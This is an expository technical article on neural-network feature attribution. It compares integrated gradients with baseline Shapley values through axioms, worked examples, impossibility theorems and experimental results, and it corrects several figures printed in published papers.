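Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself, not just its difference from the baseline's score. The baseline should also carry no signal. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. No real sentence has this representation, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is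 a natural limit.

### What completeness secures

Completeness lets a user add up attributions and compare the totals, which a ranking of features alone would not allow. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. If the baseline score is near zero, the individual atoms must account for the remaining 57%.

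The paper's most convincing applications, though, involve patterns that led to a further check and do not depend on the exact size of an attribution. In another chemistry network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbors. Inspecting the architecture showed that the network did not fully combine the information about atoms and atom pairs, so it could not tell these atoms apart. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they seek, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

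Sundararajan and colleagues define the axiom Sensitivity(a) for an input that differs from the baseline in only one feature. If the outputs also differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient at the input violates this axiom in the ReLU example. They argue that completeness implies the axiom, because the whole change in output must be attributed to that feature.

Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this argument requires all unchanged features to receive zero. Integrated gradients meets this condition because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for an unchanged feature. Every other monotone path method also meets it, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value cannot move along a monotone path. Completeness alone is not enough. A rule that always credits the first feature with the whole change in output is complete, but it gives nothing to the second feature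 when only the second has changed.

A path that is not monotone can fail in the same way. Let $F = x_1(1-x_2)$, and let the input move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The endpoints differ only in $x_1$, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path first raises $x_2$ to 1, then raises $x_1$ to 1, then lowers $x_2$ back to 0. While $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ equals 1, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero. The path method therefore attributes zero to $x_1$ and the whole increase to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has the same value at both endpoints. The 2017 paper discusses only monotone paths, but its formal definition of a path does not require monotonicity.

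Even on a monotone path, the guarantee applies only when the baseline and the input differ in a single feature and produce different outputs. If the output rises along the path and then returns to its baseline value, that feature receives zero attribution, however strongly it affects the model along the way.

### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if their layers and weights differ. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by noting that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent one function in several ways. Training may end at any of them, depending for example on the initial weights, and this should not affect the explanation of the output.

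Gradients satisfy the axiom because they are derivatives of the function itself. Software computes them by working backward through the layers and multiplying the derivatives it finds there. If the output $F$ depends on an intermediate quantity $u$, and $u$ depends on an earlier quantity $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dz} = \frac{dF}{du}\,\frac{du}{dz},$$

so the result is the same whichever intermediate quantities the network uses. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients at points that depend only on $x$ and $x'$, so it inherits the property.

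DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods, also work backward through the layers, but they use finite differences instead of derivatives. Under DeepLIFT's rescale rule, the slope of a unit is the change in its output between the baseline and the actual input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. This solves the flat-gradient problem. In $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the slope is 1/2 and the full change of 1 is attributed to $x$.

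The 2017 paper explains the weakness of these methods by saying that finite differences have no chain rule. The inequality it prints to show this is actually an equality, because the intermediate difference cancels. Along a single chain of units, finite differences multiply correctly. The trouble begins where a unit combines several inputs, as in the paper's counterexample:

$$\begin{aligned}
f(x_1,x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\\
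g(x_1,x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

If $x_1 \ge 1$, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, and if $x_1 < 1$, both outputs are zero. The two networks therefore compute the same function. From $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$ the output rises from 0 to 1, and the rescale rule gives the following results:

| Network | Slope of the unit fed by $x_1$ | Slope of the final unit | Finite differences: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Integrated gradients: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
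|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $3/3 = 1$ | $1/2$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $g$ | $2/3$ | $1/1 = 1$ | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In $f$, the constant −1 sits in the final unit, where it lowers the unit's slope and so reduces the attributions of both features. In $g$, it sits in a unit that only $x_1$ feeds, so it reduces only the attribution of $x_1$. Integrated gradients follows the line $(3t, t)$, on which both networks output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1)$. From $t = 1/2$ onward, the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1, so both networks get attributions of $3/2$ and $-1/2$. The finite-difference attributions add up to 1 for each network, so checking completeness would not reveal the inconsistency.

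Two other methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail on the same function in a different way. For any fixed $x_1$ above 1, the output falls as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1 - 1$. Both methods still give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every input, because they block negative signals on the way back through a ReLU.

Any method that uses only the values or gradients of $F$ satisfies implementation invariance. The baseline Shapley method does, because it evaluates $F$ only at the corners of the box. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also list SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based explanations, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The axiom is therefore a reason to prefer integrated gradients to DeepLIFT, but not to the baseline Shapley method.

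Implementation invariance also does not cover networks that agree only on realistic inputs. For example, if realistic features are always 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-2)$ agree on every realistic input but differ elsewhere. A developer who wants to know how a network computes its output, such as which unit stays inactive, needs a method that distinguishes $f$ from $g$. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the logic a network uses.

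### When the line runs along a kink

The 2017 paper assumes only that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, which allows cases such as $\max(x_1,x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the integral is undefined. Software will still return numbers, commonly by setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to zero. With that convention, writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ gives attributions of 0 and 1, while writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ gives 1 and 0. The sum is correct both times, but the individual attributions depend on the implementation.

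Such a case is unlikely if the feature values are arbitrary real numbers, but images contain many equal values. For example, if a unit subtracts one pixel from its neighbor and has no constant term, its input stays at zero along the whole line from a black baseline to a patch of uniform color, because both pixels brighten together.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn examined whether a smooth version of the network would give the same attributions. Replace every ReLU with the softplus function

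$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha},$$

a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows, and call the new network $F_\alpha$. They prove that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\mathrm{IG}(x,x',F_\alpha) = \mathrm{IG}(x,x',F)$$

under a condition on the line from $x'$ to $x$. The theorem covers feed-forward networks with finitely many units, built from ReLUs and analytic functions, which are functions that equal their Taylor series near every point. Maximum and softmax layers are included. For each such network, they show that there is an open set $U$ that fills the box apart from a set of volume zero. Near every point of $U$, the network coincides with an analytic function, and the gradient of $F_\alpha$ converges to that of $F$. The condition is that the line lies in $U$ for almost all $t$. It may cross kinks, but it may not run along one.

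The networks $f$ and $g$ meet the condition between $(0,0)$ and $(3,1)$ because the line crosses their kinks at isolated points. After smoothing, they no longer compute exactly the same function, but the attributions of both converge to 1.5 and −0.5.

Where the condition fails, smoothing does not restore implementation invariance, because the limit can exist and still depend on a redundant unit. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, the softplus derivative at zero is 1/2 for every $\alpha$, so the smooth versions give 1/2 to each feature, which seems reasonable for the undefined case. Applying ReLU twice, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$, does not change the output, because the input to the second ReLU is never negative. But the smooth versions now give 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, again for every $\alpha$.

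### Small changes in the input

A user might expect nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this for functions with a well-behaved gradient. Suppose $\nabla F$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most $L$ times their distance, and suppose $|\partial F/\partial x_i|$ never exceeds $M$. If feature $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $\bar x$ with the same baseline,

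$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(x)-\mathrm{IG}_i(\bar x)| \le \Bigl(M+\frac{|b_i-a_i|}{2}\,L\Bigr)\,\|x-\bar x\| .$$

The term $M$ accounts for the change in the factor $x_i - x_i'$, and the other term accounts for the movement of the line. When the input moves by a distance $d$, the point at time $t$ moves by $td$, so the gradient there changes by at most $Ltd$. Averaging over $t$ gives $Ld/2$, which is then multiplied by the range of the feature.

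The bound can fail completely for networks with ReLU or maximum layers, because their gradients jump. An example is $F = |x_1-x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 0.001 at both $(1, 1.001)$ and $(1, 0.999)$, but the attributions are −1 and 1.001 at the first input and 1 and −0.999 at the second. The lines from the baseline to the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the kink $x_1 = x_2$, where both partial derivatives change sign. The attribution to $x_1$ therefore differs by 2 between the inputs, and moving them closer together on either side of the kink does not shrink this gap. Each baseline Shapley attribution changes by 0.001 between the same two inputs.

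This jump does not happen for every ReLU network. If the line crosses the kinks without running along any of them, a small change in the input shifts the crossing points and the attributions only slightly. Softplus units make the gradient Lipschitz, but they do not remove the problem in practice. A softplus unit's derivative changes at a rate of up to $\alpha/4$, so a close approximation to ReLU has a large $L$, and the jump becomes a very steep slope.

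### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to learn how the model's output behaves near $x$, rather than how to divide a change in it. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that complete and linear methods cannot guarantee better answers to these questions than a coin toss.

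They treat the question as a statistical test. Fix an input, a feature $j$, a radius $\delta$, and two candidate behaviors of the model as $x_j$ varies within $\delta$, for instance rising and falling. A user who sees only the attribution must decide which behavior the model has, and may randomize. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behavior, and $q$ the lowest over all models with the second. By the theorem, $p + q \le 1$ for every decision rule, a bound that a coin toss reaches without using the attribution, since it gives $p = q = 1/2$.

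The theorem needs two assumptions besides the properties of the method:

- The feature varies continuously around $x_j$, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range within $\delta$ of it. For integrated gradients, $x_j'$ must be more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain either behavior near $x_j$, continued elsewhere by a function with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviors.

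"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the literature. It requires that, in an additively separable model, each feature get the same attribution it would get if its own component were the entire model. Together with completeness, this means that feature $j$'s attribution equals the change in its own component.

The proof therefore needs only models that depend on a single feature. Its attribution is $F(x_j) - F(x_j')$, which fixes the difference between two points on a curve and leaves the slope at either of them free. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, all of the following models are possible:

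| Output from 0 to 0.9 | Output from 0.9 to 1.1 | Attribution at 1 | Effect of a slight increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 0.9 | Rises to 1.1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 | None |
| Rises from 0 to 1.1 | Falls to 0.9 | 1 | Output falls |
| Falls from 0 to −0.1 | Rises to 0.1 | 0 | Output rises |

A positive attribution thus does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Methods with both properties exist, and their attributions correctly report the change from the baseline, but this change does not determine the model's behavior near the input. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarize the paper as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. Extra knowledge about the model can make it possible to infer its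 behavior near the input. If the user knows that the model is linear, or that its output never falls as income rises, the theorem's assumption of a rich class of models no longer holds.

The gradient at the input correctly gives the effect of a slight increase for all four models in the table. Sundararajan and his co-authors counted the zero gradient of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ as a failure, but zero is the right answer if the question is what a small change at $x = 2$ would do. An attribution of 1 is misleading for that question.

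Bilodeau and colleagues go further and state that, for a small enough $\delta$, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, in any class of models with a gradient at $x$. This is too broad, because the same $\delta$ has to work for the whole class. The model $K(x_j-1)^2$ has a zero gradient at 1 for every $K$, but for large $K$ its output changes a great deal within $\delta$ of 1. The claim holds if the models share a bound on how quickly their gradients can change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a matching conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be, and they show that gradients are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions and that SHAP is not informative for decision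 trees. The gradient is thus better suited to local questions, but it also requires a restriction on the models.

A guarantee for the worst model in a large class is demanding, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages over models. They consider the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, at the input $x = 1$. They state that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline values $X$ lies between 1/2 and 1. This statement lacks a condition on the average of $X$ itself. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models. The stated range is correct if the baseline values average zero.

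### The experiments and the alternatives

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on trained networks, using five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and abalone ages, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. The two tasks were to tell from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. For each task, they tried 40 thresholds on the attribution and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

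SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around the input) did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random.

The task about direction handicaps attributions in a way the theorem does not require. The test predicts an increase whenever the attribution exceeds a threshold, whichever side of the baseline the feature is on. For the linear model $F = 2x_1$ with a baseline of 0, an input of −1 receives an attribution of −2, although raising $x_1$ raises the output. Dividing the attribution by $x_1 - x_1'$ would recover the slope of 2. On the tabular data, the zero baseline is the average of each feature. Many values therefore lie below it, and the sign of the attribution is often misleading even for a linear model. This cannot happen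 when the baseline is the lowest value of each feature, and integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline. SHAP has the same problem as the zero baseline because it measures contributions from the average over the training data.

The image results are weak evidence against complete methods in particular, because local methods failed too. The experiment also treated each pixel as a feature and sampled only ten pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to a black pixel, however much brightening that pixel would change the output. The experiments used 20 steps for integrated gradients, the low end of the recommended range. The theorem is stronger evidence than these experiments because it applies to every decision rule, including one that divides by the distance from the baseline.

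However, the theorem does not cover one of the paper's motivating examples. In a study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. The theorem assumes continuous features, or at least features with more than a few values, but a criterion either applies or does not. The inference is still unsafe because a criterion may help in some combinations and hurt in others, so the average can be zero.

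Other impossibility results start from correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. The theorem on complete and linear methods requires complex models, and *Sum-of-Parts* describes its own assumptions as the opposite. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Completeness here is a property of the ranking, and the proof relies on different models fitting the data about equally well. Neither result is about how a given model behaves near a given input.

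Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly as an alternative, so *Sum-of-Parts* is not quite fair when it also criticizes them for reporting only negative results without a clear way forward. To test whether a watermark matters, one changes its pixels at random within the range of interest, runs the model each time, and checks whether the output changes. If the feature has no effect, the test never gives a false positive. If the effect exceeds a chosen size, and there is a known limit to how steeply the model can change, the probability of missing it shrinks geometrically with the number of runs. For ten pixels, a model that changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and an output change of 1% within a 5% range, roughly 20,000 runs detect the effect with a probability of over 90%. Integrated gradients usually needs no more than a few hundred gradient calls, but it does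 not measure the same thing. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so direct testing is better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to searching a whole image.

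## Where integrated gradients and Shapley values differ, 2017 onwards

A 2011 theorem by Sun and Sundararajan implies that integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley method agree for every baseline and input only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. Trained networks rarely have this form, so the two methods usually give different attributions. For smooth functions, a Taylor series gives the exact difference. For ReLU networks, the difference depends on where the kinks lie in the box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners.

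### The monomial rule

Let $z_i = x_i - x_i'$ be the change in feature $i$. Consider a product of powers of the distances from the baseline, in which only the features in a set $S$ occur:

$$M(y) = \prod_{i\in S}(y_i-x_i')^{k_i}, \qquad k_i \ge 1 .$$

Let $d$ be the sum of the exponents and $s$ the number of features in $S$. The product is zero at the baseline and equals $z^k = \prod_{i\in S} z_i^{k_i}$ at the input. On the diagonal, $y_i - x_i' = tz_i$, so every factor shrinks by the same proportion and

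$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 k_i\,t^{d-1}z^k\,dt = \frac{k_i}{d}\,z^k .$$

Integrated gradients therefore divides the value in proportion to the exponents. The baseline Shapley method looks only at the corners of the box, where $M$ is zero until every feature in $S$ has switched. The last of these features to switch receives the whole value. Each feature is last in a fraction $1/s$ of the orders, so

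$$\mathrm{BS}_i = \frac1s\,z^k .$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later used the division by exponents as an axiom in one of their characterizations of integrated gradients.

Now suppose that $F$ equals its Taylor series around the baseline, with coefficients $c_k$, and that the series converges absolutely at $x$. Both methods then work term by term, and subtracting one result from the other gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \mathrm{BS}_i = \sum_{k:\,k_i\ge 1} c_k\left(\frac{k_i}{d_k}-\frac1{s_k}\right)z^k ,$$

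where $d_k$ and $s_k$ are the degree of each term and the number of features in it. Terms with a single feature drop out because both fractions equal 1. Multilinear terms drop out because every exponent is 1 and the degree equals the number of features. The lowest terms that remain have the form $z_i^2z_j$ or $z_iz_j^2$. Up to third order, the difference is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i-\mathrm{BS}_i \approx \frac1{12}\sum_{j\ne i} z_iz_j\left(\frac{\partial^3F}{\partial x_i^2\partial x_j}\,z_i-\frac{\partial^3F}{\partial x_i\partial x_j^2}\,z_j\right),$$

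with the derivatives taken at the baseline. Moving the input halfway towards the baseline reduces this difference to an eighth, whereas the change in $F$ typically falls only to about half. For smooth functions, then, the choice of method matters mainly when the input is far from the baseline.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on $(x_1+x_2)^3$ from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$. Expanding the cube shows where their figures come from:

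| Term | Value at (5, 1) | Given to $x_1$ by integrated gradients | Given to $x_1$ by baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 |

The formula also simplifies a calculation by Feng and colleagues, who work out both attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ with an arbitrary baseline. Their two expressions look quite different, but subtracting them leaves only $-z_1z_2^2/6$ for $x_1$. The baseline itself disappears because the only term with unequal exponents in the expansion, $z_1z_2^2$, always has coefficient 1. The size of the difference is therefore 1/6 both from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the total change is 1, and from $(10,10)$ to $(11,11)$, where the total change is 331.

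### Agreement from a fixed baseline

With the baseline fixed, the difference formula implies that the methods agree for every input near the baseline exactly when, in each term with $c_k \ne 0$, all the features that appear have the same exponent. If the methods agree for all these inputs, the right-hand side of the formula is a power series in $z$ that is zero around the origin, so all its coefficients are zero. Each term with $c_k \ne 0$ must then satisfy $k_i/d_k = 1/s_k$ for every feature in it, so its features have equal exponents. Conversely, if the features in every such term have equal exponents, the difference is zero.

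Near the baseline, such a function is a sum of functions of single products:

$$F(x) = F(x') + \sum_{S} g_S\Bigl(\prod_{i\in S}(x_i-x_i')\Bigr), \qquad g_S(0)=0 .$$

With a zero baseline, $x_1^2x_2^2$, $e^{x_1x_2}$ and $\sin(x_1x_2x_3)$ qualify, but $x_1^2x_2$ does not. The 2011 class is the special case in which $g_S$ is linear for every set of two or more features.

Moving the baseline can destroy the agreement because it changes the expansion. Around $(1,0)$, the function $x_1^2x_2^2$ becomes

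$$(1+z_1)^2z_2^2 = z_2^2 + 2z_1z_2^2 + z_1^2z_2^2 .$$

The middle term has unequal exponents and equals 2 at $(2,1)$. Integrated gradients attributes 4/3 of a unit to $x_2$ from this term, and the baseline Shapley method attributes 1. This difference of 1/3 accounts for the gap between the attributions of about 2.83 and 2.5 in the earlier example.

### Kinked functions

A ReLU network is usually made of linear pieces. If the whole box lies within one piece, both methods give the same attributions, so any difference comes from kinks inside the box.

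Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley method give different attributions for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal $(t,3t)$, where the first feature is smaller for all $t>0$ and alone determines the minimum. The derivatives are therefore 1 and 0, and the attributions are $(1,0)$. The baseline Shapley method uses only the corners, where the minimum is zero unless both features have moved to their input values, so it splits the credit equally and gives $(1/2,1/2)$.

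Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function at $(5,1)$, where integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to $x_2$. For the baseline Shapley method they print 2.5 and −1.5, and explain the signs by saying that $x_1$ tends to increase the minimum and $x_2$ to decrease it. These numbers are wrong. The paper's own definition gives 1/2 to each feature, and neither attribution can be negative because the minimum never falls when a feature rises.

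The attributions for the maximum follow from those for the minimum by linearity, since $\min(x_1,x_2)+\max(x_1,x_2) = x_1+x_2$. At $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives $(0,3)$ and the baseline Shapley method gives $(0.5,2.5)$. Feng and colleagues single out the maximum because it arises naturally in ReLU networks. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ its full value when $x_1>x_2$, not whenever $x_1+x_2>0$, as they state.

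A single ReLU unit can also divide credit in two ways. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the unit is active on the diagonal from $t=1/3$ onward, with derivatives 1 and 2. Integrated gradients therefore gives $(2/3,4/3)$. The outputs at the corners are 0 at $(0,0)$, 0 at $(1,0)$, 1 at $(0,1)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$. The first feature adds nothing if it switches first and 1 if it switches last, so the baseline Shapley method gives $(1/2,3/2)$. Changing the threshold from 1 to a general value $b$ shows how the two methods diverge:

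| Threshold $b$ | Output at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.83, 1.67 | 0.75, 1.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67, 1.33 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives attributions in the ratio 1 to 2 at every threshold, because both derivatives become nonzero at the same point on the path. The ratio of the baseline Shapley values depends on which features can activate the unit on their own.

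The triangles above and below the diagonal, used to prove the 2011 theorem, also explain why the methods agree at $b = 1.5$. The unit's mixed derivative is zero except on the kink, the line $x_1+2x_2=b$, so the whole interaction lies on that line, spread evenly along it. Integrated gradients gives $x_2$ its baseline Shapley value plus half the interaction above the diagonal minus half the interaction below it. At $b=1$ the interaction is 1/3 above the diagonal and 2/3 below it, so $x_2$ receives 1/6 less under integrated gradients. At $b=1.5$ the diagonal cuts the kink in half, so the two methods give $x_2$ the same amount.

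### Proportionality or monotonicity

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the choice between the two methods to two axioms from cost sharing. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, while the baseline Shapley method satisfies demand monotonicity. For the cube, they consider integrated gradients' division into 180 and 36 a bit more principled because it matches the 5 to 1 ratio between the features. They don't find either method clearly better for the minimum.

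By itself, proportionality applies only to functions of a plain sum of the inputs. Combined with affine scale invariance, it applies to any function of a weighted sum, so the inputs can have different units, such as an age and an income. This includes any single ReLU unit that receives the features directly. Each feature's share is then proportional to its weight times its change from the baseline.

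Demand monotonicity matters when people compare explanations. Suppose a lender's model never lowers a score as income rises. If two applicants differ only in income, the baseline Shapley method never gives income a smaller attribution for the applicant who earns more. Integrated gradients can give it a smaller one, as in the cost-sharing example where a larger order lowered the bill.

Many explanations called Shapley values use neither integrated gradients nor the baseline Shapley method. The conditional version defines a coalition's worth as the average output over data that match the input on the coalition's features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can credit a feature the model never uses. In their example, the model is $y^2$ and the input is $x=5$, $y=5$. Almost all the data have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. The only data point with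 $x=5$ also has $y=5$, so fixing either feature at 5 raises the average output to 25. The conditional version divides the change of about 22.5 equally and gives about 11.25 to the unused feature $x$. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley method both give $x$ zero.

The same thing happened with real data from 442 diabetes patients. The linear model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

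### Computing cost and tree ensembles

Computing the exact baseline Shapley value requires the output at all $2^n$ corners. This is easy for ten features, which need 1,024 evaluations, but infeasible for an image. Sampling feature orders reduces the work, though each order still takes $n+1$ evaluations.

Integrated gradients avoids this growth but needs a useful gradient, which tree ensembles lack. A decision tree's output is constant except at its splits, where it jumps. For example, suppose a tree returns 1 if $x_1>0.4$ and $x_2>0.7$, and 0 otherwise. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the output rises by 1, but the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so integrated gradients gives zero to both features and completeness fails. The baseline Shapley method gives 1/2 to each.

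Generalized integrated gradients, a 2019 extension, adds up both the gradients and the jumps along the straight line. If the line crosses a split on one feature, that feature receives the whole jump. If it crosses splits on several features at the same point, the method divides the jump by the Shapley value, treating the regions around that point as coalitions. In the example, the function doesn't jump when the line crosses $x_1=0.4$ but does when it later crosses $x_2=0.7$, so $x_2$ receives everything. The members of the second chamber received the whole value in the two-chamber voting game for the same reason.

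*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* presents it as an advantage that this extension recovers the Shapley value for trees with on/off features. It does so if all splits lie at 0.5, because the line then crosses them all at once, at the center of the box. Moving one split to 0.4 leaves the tree's output unchanged for every on/off input but can change the attributions. Feng and colleagues do not consider the extension particularly novel, since it uses the baseline Shapley method at the jumps. They recommend using that method throughout because tree models are so common.

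### Unfamiliar inputs along the path

Both methods evaluate a model at inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. With a black baseline, the straight line used by integrated gradients passes through darker versions of the same photograph. The corners of the box, which Shapley values use, are photographs with some pixels replaced by black, and Sundararajan and Najmi consider these less realistic. For tabular data, corners can combine one person's age with another person's work history. If a feature is a category, points on the straight line may be meaningless because they fall between two categories. Hama and colleagues avoid both problems by using only observed data, arguing that other methods may evaluate combinations that could never occur.

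Geoff Ward and two colleagues at the lending-software company Zest AI tested this problem in their 2020 study of path choice. They had helped to develop generalized integrated gradients, which they compared with baseline Shapley values averaged over many baselines. Their test has two features, and the true probability of the second class is

$$P = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(8(x_2-f(x_1))\bigr), \qquad f(x_1)=1-x_1-(4x_1-2)^{11}.$$

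They drew 300 training points around $(0,0)$ and 300 around $(1,1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.4 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. The corner $(1,0)$ is therefore about 500 times less likely than the midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$. They trained a tree ensemble on these points, explained 20 points on the line $x_1=x_2$, and used the 600 training points as baselines. They then retrained the model with 25, 100 or 200 extra points spread uniformly over a wider area, keeping the same baselines.

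| Extra training points | Ratio of $x_1$ to $x_2$, averaged baseline Shapley | Ratio on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 | About 1 |
| 25 | Begins to rise | Rises less |
| 100 | Exceeds 2 for some points | Little changed |
| 200 | Up to 6 | Relatively stable |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the edge paths make attributions sensitive to regions where the model is uncertain. They recommend the straight line by default.

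The true probability suggests that the Shapley ratio moved towards its correct value as the extra points improved the model near the corners. For every $x_2$ between 0 and 1, the true probability is practically 0 at $x_1=0$ and practically 1 at $x_1=1$. The exact baseline Shapley value of the true function from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ therefore gives the whole change to $x_1$. The straight-line path gives almost exactly half to each feature, because it crosses the class boundary near the center, where both features matter equally. The original Shapley ratio of 1 was stable only because the trees' predictions were wrong in the empty regions.

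The experiment still supports the narrower claim that the straight line gave nearly its final answer with the original 600 points, while the Shapley value required data from places where data are rare. A user with no such data should be cautious about attributions that depend on the corners. However, the researchers chose this single artificial problem to bring out the difference, so it does not show how often real models behave this way.

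### Later comparisons on trained networks

Feng and colleagues measured the difference between the two methods on ReLU networks trained on simulated data. Each training set had 10,000 examples, with features drawn uniformly between −1 and 2, and the baseline was 0.5 for every feature. The first target function was additively separable, so both methods would give identical attributions for it. The trained network only approximated this function and contained small interactions between features, so its attributions differed slightly between the methods.

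The second target function included the interactions $x_1x_2$, $0.5x_3x_4^2$, $2\max(x_5,x_6)$ and $1.5|x_7+x_8|$. The differences on the trained network were not much larger than those on the true function, and the paper concludes that they are not excessively big. But some individual differences are much larger than the average. If $x_5=2$ and $x_6=1.99$, the term $2\max(x_5,x_6)$ rises by 3 from the baseline. Integrated gradients attributes all of this increase to $x_5$, while the baseline Shapley method attributes only about 1.51 to $x_5$. The difference is about three times the standard deviation of the noise in the data.

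The two methods can diverge much further on images. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, connect them with a method that puts the pixels in a random order, divides the order into groups of equal size, and moves one group at a time from the baseline to the input. The pixels in a group move together along a straight line. Averaging over all orders gives the baseline Shapley method if each group contains one pixel, and integrated gradients if a single group contains every pixel. For any group size, the method satisfies eight axioms that baseline Shapley and integrated gradients share, including completeness, dummy, linearity and affine scale invariance.

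They tested this on 40 small images of clothing with 784 pixels each, using 10,000 sampled orders to approximate the baseline Shapley value. The error was the squared distance from this approximation divided by the approximation's squared size, so attributing zero to every pixel gives an error of 1. With eight groups, the error came very close to zero. Two pixels then share a group only about one time in eight, so for most pairs one pixel still finishes changing before the other starts. With a single group, which is integrated gradients, the error never fell below 1.1, so integrated gradients estimated the baseline Shapley value less accurately than attributing zero to every pixel.

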